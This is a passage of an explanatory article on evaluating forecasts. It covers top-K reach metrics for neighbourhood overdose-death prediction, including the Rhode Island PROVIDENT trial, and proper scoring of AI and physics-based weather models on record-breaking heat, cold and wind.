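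With a budget for three sites, the order reverses. Model E adds site 1 and reaches 19 of a possible 23 deaths, while Model F adds site 6 and stays at 14. The evaluator therefore has to set K from the agency's budget before seeing any results, because someone who chose K afterwards could make either model win. Heuton and colleagues tested only K = 100 and warn that other values may change the ranking of methods.

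BPR still ignores the order within the list and everything below rank K. Its denominator also depends partly on chance. Suppose 1,620 tracts all had the same underlying risk, an average of 1.2 deaths a year, so that only chance decided where the deaths fell. The 100 tracts with the most deaths would have about 370 in total, but any 100 tracts chosen in advance would have about 120. Even a forecaster who knew every tract's true risk could expect a BPR of only about 32%. If a model has a BPR of 62%, a better model could therefore not necessarily find the other 38%.

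Researchers in Rhode Island independently adopted a metric similar to BPR that divides the deaths in the chosen places by all deaths in the state. In any one year and for a given K, neither metric's denominator depends on the model, so both metrics rank models identically. The Rhode Island version is easier to explain to a health department, because "40% of deaths occurred in the places we chose" makes sense without a list of the places that turned out to have the most deaths. However, its maximum depends on how concentrated the deaths are, so Heuton and colleagues prefer BPR for comparing results from different periods.

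### Massachusetts and Cook County

Heuton and colleagues tested the models on deaths in Massachusetts (1,620 tracts) in 2020 and 2021, and in Cook County, Illinois (1,328 tracts), which includes Chicago, in 2021 and 2022. The models' inputs included each tract's past deaths and location, and most models also used its rank on measures of social vulnerability such as poverty and housing. The figures below are means over 50 random subsets of the tracts, each with 1,370 tracts in Massachusetts or 1,078 in Cook County.

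| Model | Massachusetts RMSE | Massachusetts BPR | Cook County RMSE | Cook County BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere (random list) | 1.92 | 25.1% | 2.46 | 21.7% |
| Historical average, four years | 1.28 | 59.8% | 1.44 | 80.1% |
| Poisson regression | 1.38 | 61.0% | 1.86 | 79.4% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.24 | 59.5% | 1.55 | 77.1% |
| Gaussian process | 1.28 | 58.2% | 1.63 | 75.7% |
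| CASTNet (neural network) | 1.47 | 54.4% | 1.53 | 75.2% |
| Bayesian spatiotemporal model | 1.23 | 62.0% | 1.47 | 80.2% |
| Negative binomial regression with neighbours' deaths | 1.31 | 62.0% | 1.42 | 79.9% |

The results for random lists show how much the maximum score on the Rhode Island version can vary. In Massachusetts, a random 100 of the 1,370 tracts contains about 7.3% of the deaths on average. Random lists had a BPR of 25.1% there, so the best 100 tracts must have had roughly 29% of the deaths. The same calculation gives about 43% for Cook County. The Bayesian model's list would therefore score about 18% in Massachusetts and 34% in Cook County on the Rhode Island version. Its lift over random choice was about 2.5 in Massachusetts and 3.7 in Cook County.

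The main finding from Massachusetts is that two models treated as tied for best on both MAE and RMSE chose tracts that differed by 18 deaths a year. Heuton and colleagues considered the Bayesian model and the Gaussian process, which predicts each tract from others nearby in space and time, tied because their ranges overlapped. But the Bayesian model's chosen tracts contained 62.0% of the best possible total, compared with 58.2% for the Gaussian process. These figures count deaths that occurred in the chosen tracts, not deaths that anyone prevented.

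The finding is weaker than it sounds. An agency would have missed those 18 deaths only if it had treated the models as tied and then happened to pick the Gaussian process. An agency that chose the model with the lowest RMSE in the Massachusetts column would have picked the Bayesian model, whose list tied for best. Negative binomial regression is stronger evidence because it has a higher RMSE than the Gaussian process, 1.31 against 1.28, and still reaches 18 more deaths a year.

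In Cook County, gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had a much lower RMSE than Poisson regression, a linear model for the logarithm of the expected count. But the trees had a lower BPR, 77.1% against 79.4%, a difference of about 15 deaths a year. (The published table gives the trees a total of 355.7 deaths, apparently a misprint, since 77.1% implies about 486.) Here too, the model with the lowest RMSE overall, a negative binomial regression, had a BPR only 0.3 percentage points below the best, so choosing it would have lost almost nothing. Heuton and colleagues call the net benefit of BPR in Cook County neutral and recommend reporting BPR alongside the error metrics.

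The comparison may also understate the conflict between the metrics. Heuton and colleagues chose every model's settings to maximise BPR on the year before the test period. A team that cared only about RMSE would have tuned for it instead, and its lists might have been worse.

The historical average's performance is the most useful result for an agency with few analysts. This method forecasts each tract's deaths as the mean of its last four years, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet. In Cook County, the tracts it listed had 505 deaths a year, and those the Bayesian model listed had 504. In Massachusetts, its BPR range of 56.8 to 62.9% included the leaders' 62.0%, but its list contained about ten fewer deaths a year than theirs. CASTNet, a neural network designed for overdose forecasting, did worse than the historical average in both places.

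The average's performance depends heavily on how many years it covers, a number Heuton and colleagues tuned on the validation year. They note that many earlier forecasting studies left out such baselines or used poor versions, such as last year's count alone or an average over too long a period. The comparison favoured the average in one respect, because for the second test year it used the deaths from the first, while the researchers fitted the regression models without any data from the test years. Even so, a complex model has to beat a tuned average to justify its added complexity.

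### What the ranges leave out

The range beside each score in Heuton and colleagues' tables runs from the lowest to the highest of the 50 subset scores, and is not a confidence interval. Each Massachusetts subset leaves out only 250 of the 1,620 tracts, so the subsets share most of their tracts and their scores vary much less than scores from independent samples would.

For a simple average over independent tracts, such as the MSE, the standard deviation across subsets is about 0.43 times the true standard error (√(250/1,370)). The lowest and highest of 50 normally distributed values lie on average about 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, so the range extends about 0.96 standard errors to either side. Such a range would capture the true value roughly two-thirds of the time instead of 95%. Drawing 500 subsets instead of 50 would widen the range without adding information about the models'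 uncertainty. BPR is not a simple average, but its ranges are probably too narrow for the same reason.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the tracts with replacement. This duplicates some tracts, but Heuton and colleagues wanted to test how well each method ranks distinct places. They could have kept their subsets and multiplied the standard deviation by √(1,370/250), or about 2.3, to undo the shrinkage. Leaving out whole groups of neighbouring tracts would be even better, because neighbours probably share a drug supply and are not independent.

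A comparison of two models also needs an interval for the difference between them on the same subsets. In Massachusetts, the Bayesian model's range was 60.0 to 63.7% and the Gaussian process's was 55.2 to 61.2%. The ranges overlap, but the Bayesian model could still have scored higher on every subset, and only the paired differences would show whether it did.

Resampling tracts cannot show how the scores would change in another year, which matters most to an agency choosing a model for next year. Estimating that change would require more test years, with each model refitted before each one. Two test years per region are very few, and all of them fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

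### Ranking and training for reach

An agency that will judge a model by BPR might do better to rank tracts and train the model with BPR in mind. *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (Heuton, Muench and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do both for models that give a probability for every possible set of counts.

Ranking sites by their expected number of deaths does not maximise expected BPR. For example, a budget might cover only one of two sites. The steady site has 7 deaths every year. The volatile site has 80 deaths in one year out of ten and none in the others, a mean of 8. Ranking by the mean selects the volatile site, which gives a BPR of 0 in nine years and 1 in the tenth, an average of 0.10. Choosing the steady site gives a BPR of 1 in nine years and 7/80 in the tenth, an average of 0.91.

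Heuton and colleagues derive a better ranking by replacing the denominator of BPR with something larger and simpler, which gives a lower bound on BPR:

1. If no site can have more than U deaths, the best K sites cannot have more than K × U. This is a constant, and maximising the resulting bound means ranking by the mean. But K × U is usually far above the real total, so the bound is loose.
2. The best K sites also cannot have more deaths than all S sites together. This is usually a much tighter limit, and maximising the bound means ranking each site by its expected share of all deaths.

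They call the second ranking the ratio estimator:

score of site s = average over simulated years of (deaths at s / deaths at all sites)

To rank sites by their expected share of all deaths, the analyst simulates many possible years from the model, divides each site's deaths by that year's total, and averages the results. This ranking is exactly optimal for the Rhode Island version of the metric, which measures the share of all deaths. Ranking sites by the average of their deaths divided by the total at that year's best K sites would maximise expected BPR exactly, using the same simulations. No bound is needed, because the best K sites' total does not depend on which sites the agency chooses.

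In a nine-site example with known true probabilities, the ratio estimator had a BPR of 0.625 at K = 3 and the mean ranking had 0.231. But the mean ranking chose three volatile sites with 24 expected deaths in total, while the ratio estimator chose three steady sites with 21. Ranking by the mean always maximises the expected number of deaths reached, so an agency that wants to reach as many deaths as possible over the long run should prefer it. The ratio estimator gives every year equal weight, however many people die in it. For overdoses the choice probably matters little, because the total over more than a thousand tracts varies far less between simulated years than a single tract's count does, and dividing by a nearly constant number hardly changes the order.

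Training is the harder problem. Statisticians usually fit such models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If the model is too simple for the data, this fit may rank sites badly. Heuton and colleagues show this with seven simulated sites, six with means from 10 to 60 and one with a mean of 100, and a model that allows only two typical levels. Maximum likelihood gives one level to the highest site and the other to the remaining six, so the model gives no way to choose which of the six belong in the top five. Assigning the top five sites to the high level would fit the counts less well but would select the right sites.

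Neural networks and similar models are hard to train directly on BPR because they learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the parameters in whichever direction improves the training objective. A small change almost never moves a site into or out of the top K, so the BPR stays the same and the gradient is zero. Heuton and colleagues solve this problem by adding random noise to the sites' scores many times and averaging the resulting top-K lists. A site near the cut-off then appears in only some of the lists, and the proportion that include it changes smoothly with its score.

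A model trained only on BPR can rank sites well and still make nonsensical forecasts, because BPR takes no account of the predicted numbers. The proposed compromise keeps maximum likelihood but requires a BPR of at least ε in every training year t. In practice, the training minimises

Σₜ [ −log p(yₜ) + λ × max(ε − BPRₜ, 0) ]

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the counts observed in year t, and λ sets the penalty for falling short of ε.

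Heuton and colleagues tried all three kinds of training on negative binomial regression, one of the best models in the 2024 comparison. Training on BPR alone raised the test BPR by 0.04 in Cook County but by less than 0.01 in Massachusetts, and made the likelihood much worse in both. The compromise gave better lists than maximum likelihood in both places, with no visible loss of likelihood. If the best 100 tracts in Cook County have about 630 deaths a year, as the earlier results imply, an improvement of 0.04 means that the chosen tracts include about 25 more deaths a year.

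The third dataset came from aerial surveys of whooping cranes, an endangered bird, at a refuge on the Texas coast. The task was to choose 50 of 1,338 squares, each 500 metres wide, to monitor over the next two months. The compromise improved BPR by up to 0.05 over maximum likelihood, but modestly reduced the likelihood.

These gains are promising but uncertain. The plotted spread of BPR values reflects only randomness in the simulations behind the ranking, not variation across test years or retrained models. The figure of "up to 0.05" also comes from the best of several settings of ε. BPR on a single validation year was so noisy that choosing models by it led to overfitting, so the researchers instead chose by likelihood among models that met a minimum BPR. The paper also does not compare its trained models with the tuned historical average, which had matched this kind of regression in Cook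 County.

### The Rhode Island trial

Rhode Island's PROVIDENT project tested whether forecasts of this kind can reduce overdoses. The state health department and researchers at universities including Brown and New York University divided the state into 809 neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Before the trial, the health department judged that local organisations could reasonably prioritise 20% of the neighbourhoods, and the partners set a target that this 20% contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths over the next six months. The list also had to include at least one neighbourhood in each of the state's 39 cities and towns, which spreads resources more evenly but lowers the maximum share of deaths that any list can capture.

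The final model, a weighted combination of two others, met the target. It captured 40.2% of deaths on average over two test periods, but only 37.0% in the first. One of its components, a set of boosted trees, narrowly missed the target with 39.5%. The difference between the two models is one or two deaths per half-year, in a state that then had fewer than 400 a year. The next two periods are better evidence because the team compared its forecasts with deaths recorded later. The model captured 44.1% of deaths in those periods, compared with 36.2% for choosing the neighbourhoods with the most past deaths.

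Past deaths were thus a weaker guide in Rhode Island than in Massachusetts or Cook County, probably because the neighbourhoods were smaller and the time periods shorter. The median neighbourhood had one overdose death in four and a half years, so historical averages were based on very few deaths. Halifax, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources*, found that simple linear models still met the target on average with census survey data and one other source, such as ambulance calls or prescription records. These models performed about as well as models that used all the available data.

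The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the 39 cities and towns either to receive the forecasts or to continue with the usual surveillance reports. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* reports six sets of predictions over that period. The team put the forecasts on an online dashboard and, according to *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, contracted with harm-reduction organisations to use them in deciding where to distribute naloxone and send outreach workers. The main outcome, listed in the registry entry that Syfrah (2021) reproduces, was the number of fatal and non-fatal overdoses per 10,000 residents.

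The team posted results to the registry on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later, Brandon Marshall, the trial's principal investigator, gave a talk on the findings. Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre (NDARC) announced the talk in *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). Neither the announcement nor Syfrah's copy of the registry entry gives the difference in overdoses between the two groups, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasts prevented any.

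Overdose deaths in Rhode Island fell from 436 in 2022 to 329 in 2024, according to Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island Overdose Deaths Decline for Second Year in a Row*. But those totals include the towns that received no forecasts, and opioid overdose deaths have fallen sharply across the United States since 2023. The causes of the national decline are in dispute. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline in U.S.* (2026) describes a study in which naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses. Only the comparison between the randomised groups can separate the effect of the forecasts from the national trend.

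Even with a good list, saving lives requires organisations to act on it, their help to reach people at risk, and that help to work. If the chosen neighbourhoods contain 44% of deaths and the extra resources prevent a fifth of those, total deaths fall by about 9%, which is hard to detect. The HEALing Communities Study, a larger trial of overdose prevention programmes, recorded 47.2 opioid deaths per 100,000 people in the communities that received its programme and 51.7 in the others, also a difference of about 9%. According to NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period*, this difference was not statistically significant. Counting non-fatal overdoses, as PROVIDENT does, gives a trial more events and so a better chance of detecting an effect.

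A successful programme can even make the forecasts look worse. If the chosen neighbourhoods would have had 44 of every 100 deaths and the programme prevents 11 of them, 33 of the remaining 89 deaths occur there. The model's measured share then drops from 44% to 37%, below the 40% target.

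## Record-breaking weather: how the tail metric decides the winner

Unlike a health agency that acts in exactly K tracts, a weather service can issue any number of warnings. A model can therefore catch more extremes simply by predicting them more often, and the result of comparing two models depends on how the metric treats the extra false alarms. In 2026 this problem was central to a dispute over whether AI weather models, which learn from past weather, can forecast record heat, cold and wind as well as physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

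### The April 2026 comparison

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All four are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time.

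The researchers defined records with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. For each of 244,450 land cells and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond those limits at midnight or noon UTC in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell had 732 readings that year, so about 0.09% of readings were heat records, 0.02% were cold records and 0.03% were wind records.

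Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all of them. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

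The AI models predicted too few records, and their values for the records that did occur were too moderate. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme values in their training data. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, told Tandon (2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*) that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three AI models belong to an "older generation".

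### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the records can mislead, as an invented example shows. A town's temperature record is 40°C. On ten days with the same weather pattern, the temperature reaches 38°C on eight days and 43°C on two, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups in advance. The conditional mean, 39°C, is the best forecast under squared error.

On the two record days, this ideal forecast is 4 degrees too low, while an alarmist who predicts 43°C every day is exactly right. An evaluator who looks only at those days will judge the alarmist perfect, although the alarmist is 5 degrees too high on the other eight. A forecaster judged only when an extreme occurs does best by always predicting one, a problem that Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

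A sound model can also produce errors that grow with the record margin. Suppose one of the two record days had reached 46°C. A model that predicts the conditional mean would forecast 39.3°C for both days, which is 3.7 degrees too low on the milder one and 6.7 degrees too low on the hotter one. Because the forecast stays the same, each extra degree in the outcome adds a degree to the error. *Beyond the record* therefore points out that the pattern in the April study is not in itself evidence of a cap.

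Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and warn against using RMSE on records as the only criterion. They also report two checks that do not select cases by their outcomes alone. In the first, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variability and measured how precision and recall changed. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. In the second, they kept only the cases that both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted to be records, and HRES had the lower error.

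### Scores for extremes

The later studies use five scores. Below, x is a single-valued forecast, y is the outcome and t is the record that a new extreme has to exceed. The formulas are for heat and wind, and the inequalities are reversed for cold.

**Outcome-weighted MSE** is the mean squared error over the records alone. With r = 1 for a record and r = 0 otherwise,

owMSE = Σ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ

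The forecast that minimises it is the average outcome given that a record occurs, however unlikely a record may be.

**Threshold-weighted MSE** averages over all cases, but only forecasts or outcomes above the record add to it. Each case contributes:

- Hit: (x − y)²
- Miss: (y − t)²
- False alarm: (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y)
- Correct rejection: 0

The conditional mean still has the best expected score. If that mean is below the record, any other forecast below the record does equally well.

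**The Brier score** is for probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** is for a forecast of the whole range of outcomes. F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was no higher than z and 0 otherwise:

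CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. For a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error.

**Threshold-weighted CRPS** adds up only the thresholds above the record:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

It measures both whether the forecast gave a record the right probability and whether it gave the right probabilities to different margins.

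The last three are proper scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Threshold-weighted CRPS stays proper because the evaluator fixes the threshold from past data and counts every case, including days when no record was broken.

The table gives the scores of the first two forecasters and two new ones for the ten days in the town. The simulator runs one realistic simulation a day, which has a 20% chance of giving 43°C and an 80% chance of giving 38°C, regardless of the actual temperature. The probability forecaster reports those two probabilities instead of a single temperature.

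| | Mean (39°C) | Alarmist (43°C) | Simulator, on average | Probability forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 4.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | |
| Outcome-weighted MSE | 16.0 | 0 | 20.0 | |
| Threshold-weighted MSE | 1.8 | 16.8 | 4.8 | |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| CRPS | 1.60 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The alarmist wins only on outcome-weighted MSE. The simulator predicts records exactly as often as they occur, but it scores worse than the mean on this metric because its records fall on the wrong days. So to win on outcome-weighted MSE, a model must either predict records too often or have some skill at predicting when they will occur; making forecasts less smooth than an average is not enough on its own.

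### The same forecasts, different winners

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, whose team includes Zhang, applied several of these scores to the same set of forecasts. They compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a third AI model. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022 and had lead times of one to ten days. They kept the record definitions from the April study but measured all four models against one dataset, the ECMWF analyses from which all the forecasts start.

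| Record | Model | Recall | Precision | Records forecast per record observed | False alarms' share of threshold-weighted MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 53% | 35% | 1.52 | 86% |
| | Aurora | 27% | 71% | 0.38 | 19% |
| | GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| Cold | HRES | 51% | 54% | 0.95 | 65% |
| | Aurora | 35% | 78% | 0.45 | 10% |
| | GraphCast | 30% | 63% | 0.48 | 35% |
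| | Pangu-Weather | 6% | 57% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Wind | HRES | 38% | 38% | 0.99 | 77% |
| | Aurora | 10% | 64% | 0.15 | 6% |
| | GraphCast | 9% | 32% | 0.27 | 33% |
| | Pangu-Weather | 4% | 24% | 0.18 | 28% |

HRES has the best tail recall for all three kinds of record, and Aurora has the best precision. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 53 and raises 99 false alarms, while Aurora catches 27 and raises 11. HRES's 26 extra hits come with 88 extra false alarms. If both models issue a warning whenever their forecast exceeds the record, HRES is the better choice for a user who considers a missed heat record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. These figures are only a rough guide because they pool all lead times and count grid cells rather than whole heatwaves. A user could also get more warnings from Aurora by setting the warning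 threshold slightly below the record.

On outcome-weighted MSE, HRES generally came first and Pangu-Weather last, as in the April study. On threshold-weighted MSE, Aurora generally came first, and at longer lead times HRES did much worse than every AI model. Even Pangu-Weather, which missed 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, often beat HRES there. Both rankings used the same forecasts, but outcome-weighted MSE leaves out false alarms, which make up most of HRES's threshold-weighted MSE.

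To find out what lay behind the reversal, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted MSE into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of always predicting the average outcome, and is the same for every model. To separate the other two parts, the researchers fitted a non-decreasing curve relating each model's forecasts to the outcomes, and used it to correct the forecasts. Miscalibration is how much this correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always predicting the average outcome.

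Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Miscalibration differed much more, and HRES's rose sharply with lead time. The models thus contained roughly the same information about coming records, but their predictions were scaled differently. When HRES predicts ten days ahead that a temperature will beat the record by 3 degrees, the actual temperature is on average much less extreme. HRES is therefore poorly calibrated as a forecast of the mean, but a single physical simulation is meant to show one possible future rather than the average of all of them.

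The two MSE variants are biased in opposite directions. Biegert and colleagues caution that threshold-weighted MSE punishes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when forecast and outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides. With a record of 40°C, a forecast of 38°C followed by an outcome of 42°C adds 4 to the total, while a forecast of 42°C followed by an outcome of 38°C adds 12. This ratio comes from the requirement that the conditional mean should score best, and doesn't reflect the harm either error does. It also favours AI models trained on squared error. Outcome-weighted MSE instead favours models that assume a record will occur. When the researchers corrected each model's forecasts using only the record cases, its outcome-weighted MSE fell by at least 85%, so most of that score measures how far a model is from making that assumption.

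A third approach is to recalibrate every model before scoring it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, had done this in June for forecasts from 2020, one of the two years in the April study. They converted each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution, with higher forecasts required to give higher distributions, and scored the results with threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, and raising the threshold to the record hardly changed the ranking. But the conversion used the same outcomes as the scoring, so these are scores the models could reach with ideal correction, not ones a weather service has achieved. The same method gave mixed results in the October study. Aurora and GraphCast scored better than HRES for cold records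 at medium to long lead times, but differences for wind were small.

The choice of region also matters. With oceans and Antarctica included, HRES's recall for heat records fell from 53% to 16%, and the number of heat records it predicted for each one observed fell from 1.52 to 0.36. Aurora then beat HRES on heat even by outcome-weighted MSE. Many of these ocean records may reflect a difference between datasets rather than unusual weather. *Beyond the record* notes that monthly maximum temperatures over tropical oceans are much higher in the ECMWF analyses than in ERA5, which supplied the old records, so the analyses "break" heat records over the tropical Atlantic almost every month.

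### Ensembles instead of single values

A probability forecast doesn't require a model to choose a single value. Weather services estimate the probability of breaking a record by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts with different starting conditions or random draws, and calculating the share that exceed the record. Zhang and Sebastian Engelke, another member of the April team, told Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that they were testing AI ensembles and suspected these had similar limits on extrapolation. Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise for temperature.

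In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble they had statistically corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019, because most weather services make such corrections. Skill is the percentage by which a model's score improves on the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble's.

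| Three days ahead | Brier skill on heat records | Records forecast per record observed | Records above every member (up to five days ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0% | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 1.04–1.06 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |

The last column shows how often every ensemble member missed the record. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was above all 50 ECMWF members even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, whereas the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to values near it. But this column, like outcome-weighted MSE, counts only cases where a record occurred, so an ensemble can improve its figure by predicting too many extremes. The corrected ECMWF ensemble matches WeatherNext 2 on this measure, but it predicts 39% too many records and has much lower Brier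 skill. A larger ensemble is also more likely to include one very hot member, and WeatherNext 2 has 64 members to ECMWF's 50.

On heat records, the RMSE of the ensemble mean was between 1.4 and 2.9 degrees for the AI ensembles and the corrected ECMWF ensemble, depending on lead time, and between 2.8 and 4.1 degrees for the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble.

*Beyond the record* compares four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on heat, cold and wind in 2022, up to ten days ahead. It uses a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2021, and measures the ensembles against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted CRPS than ECMWF's on temperature records, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements were 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold.

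The study then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps based on each place's usual variability. If AI models had a hard limit near their training extremes, their advantage should shrink as the threshold rises. For heat it grew instead, to between 55 and 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. This evidence is limited, because only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme. Part of the growth also came from the ECMWF ensemble predicting eight times as many of these extremes as ERA5 contained.

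Wind was the exception. For wind records two days ahead, WeatherNext 2, U-Cast and ArchesWeatherGen improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 16 to 19%, but GenCast-mini, a lightweight model, was 29% worse. At two standard deviations beyond the record and ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were also about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 predicted five times as many of these extreme winds as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen did better than ECMWF's ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

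A good score over all cases can also hide weak forecasts of the records themselves. For heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the ECMWF ensemble by 21% on threshold-weighted CRPS, but about 99% of that gain came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability than the ensemble to extremes that didn't happen. On the records alone, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, and a comparison on records alone is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Still, an emergency planner might reasonably want to know that almost all of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms. For cold at two standard deviations beyond the record, the gain came from the extremes themselves. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS on those cases was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the ECMWF ensemble.

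### Which data count as the truth

All these studies take their outcomes from a gridded dataset. The two common choices, ERA5 and the analyses that start the HRES forecasts, are produced with ECMWF's weather model and are not direct measurements. ERA5 uses an older version of the model at a resolution of about 31 kilometres. The HRES analyses use a newer version at about 9 kilometres and show more detail in mountains and along coasts.

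ERA5 and the ECMWF analyses often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analyses, but only 317,268 in both. Switching the evaluation from ERA5 to the analyses therefore removes 49% of the original events, and switching the other way removes 60%.

The choice of reference dataset can also change which model wins. Measured against the ECMWF analyses, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat records. Measured against ERA5, their Brier scores on records were worse than the ensemble's three days ahead, when the forecasts were for midnight UTC, but better twelve hours later. An earlier model from the same family as WeatherGen, trained only on ERA5, beat the ensemble when measured against ERA5 but did worst of all against the analyses. Models seem to learn the quirks of their training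 dataset, so measuring them against that dataset gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they predict the weather.

Checking forecasts against weather stations partly avoids this problem, although both datasets use station readings as inputs. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. Both models' gains were larger on the grid. All the ensembles missed more records at the stations than on the grid. Of the station records, 50 to 52% were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62 to 63% were above every member of ECMWF's.

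The April study followed the usual convention of measuring the AI models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against the ECMWF analyses. *Beyond the record* repeats its comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, measuring all models against the same dataset each time. For the heat and cold records in ERA5, forecast two days ahead, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES when errors were measured against ERA5. HRES had the lowest RMSE when the same forecasts of the same events were measured against the analyses. For observed wind records, HRES had a lower RMSE than the AI models with every combination of datasets and at every lead time tested.

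Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also measuring operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the analyses, and HRES again did better. This agrees with the repeat study, which found the reversal only when both were scored against ERA5.

### Neighbouring places and days

On 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all broke their July heat records. The same heatwave caused all three records, so a model that underestimated it in one city was likely to do so in the others. Neighbouring grid cells are even more alike, and a heatwave usually lasts several days. A weather study therefore has far fewer independent cases than total cases.

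The April study and Biegert and colleagues both calculate confidence intervals as if every cell and time were independent. If the 162,751 heat records of 2020 came from 1,000 separate weather events, and all the cells in an event shared the same error, the true standard error would be about 13 times the calculated one. Zhang and colleagues reduced the dependence in time by keeping only the most extreme record in each cell and month, and HRES still won. They left the dependence between places to future work. Biegert and colleagues expect accounting for it to widen their intervals.

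Wessel and colleagues handle the problem with two methods. Both first average all the cells on a given day, which reduces more than 120 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each lead time to about 365 daily scores.

The Diebold–Mariano test is a paired test for forecasts made over time. For each day, the analyst subtracts one model's average score from the other's. If the two models are equally good, these differences average zero in the long run. The test statistic is the mean difference d̄ divided by its standard error over T days:

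DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

V = γ₀ + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γₖ, for k = 1 to L

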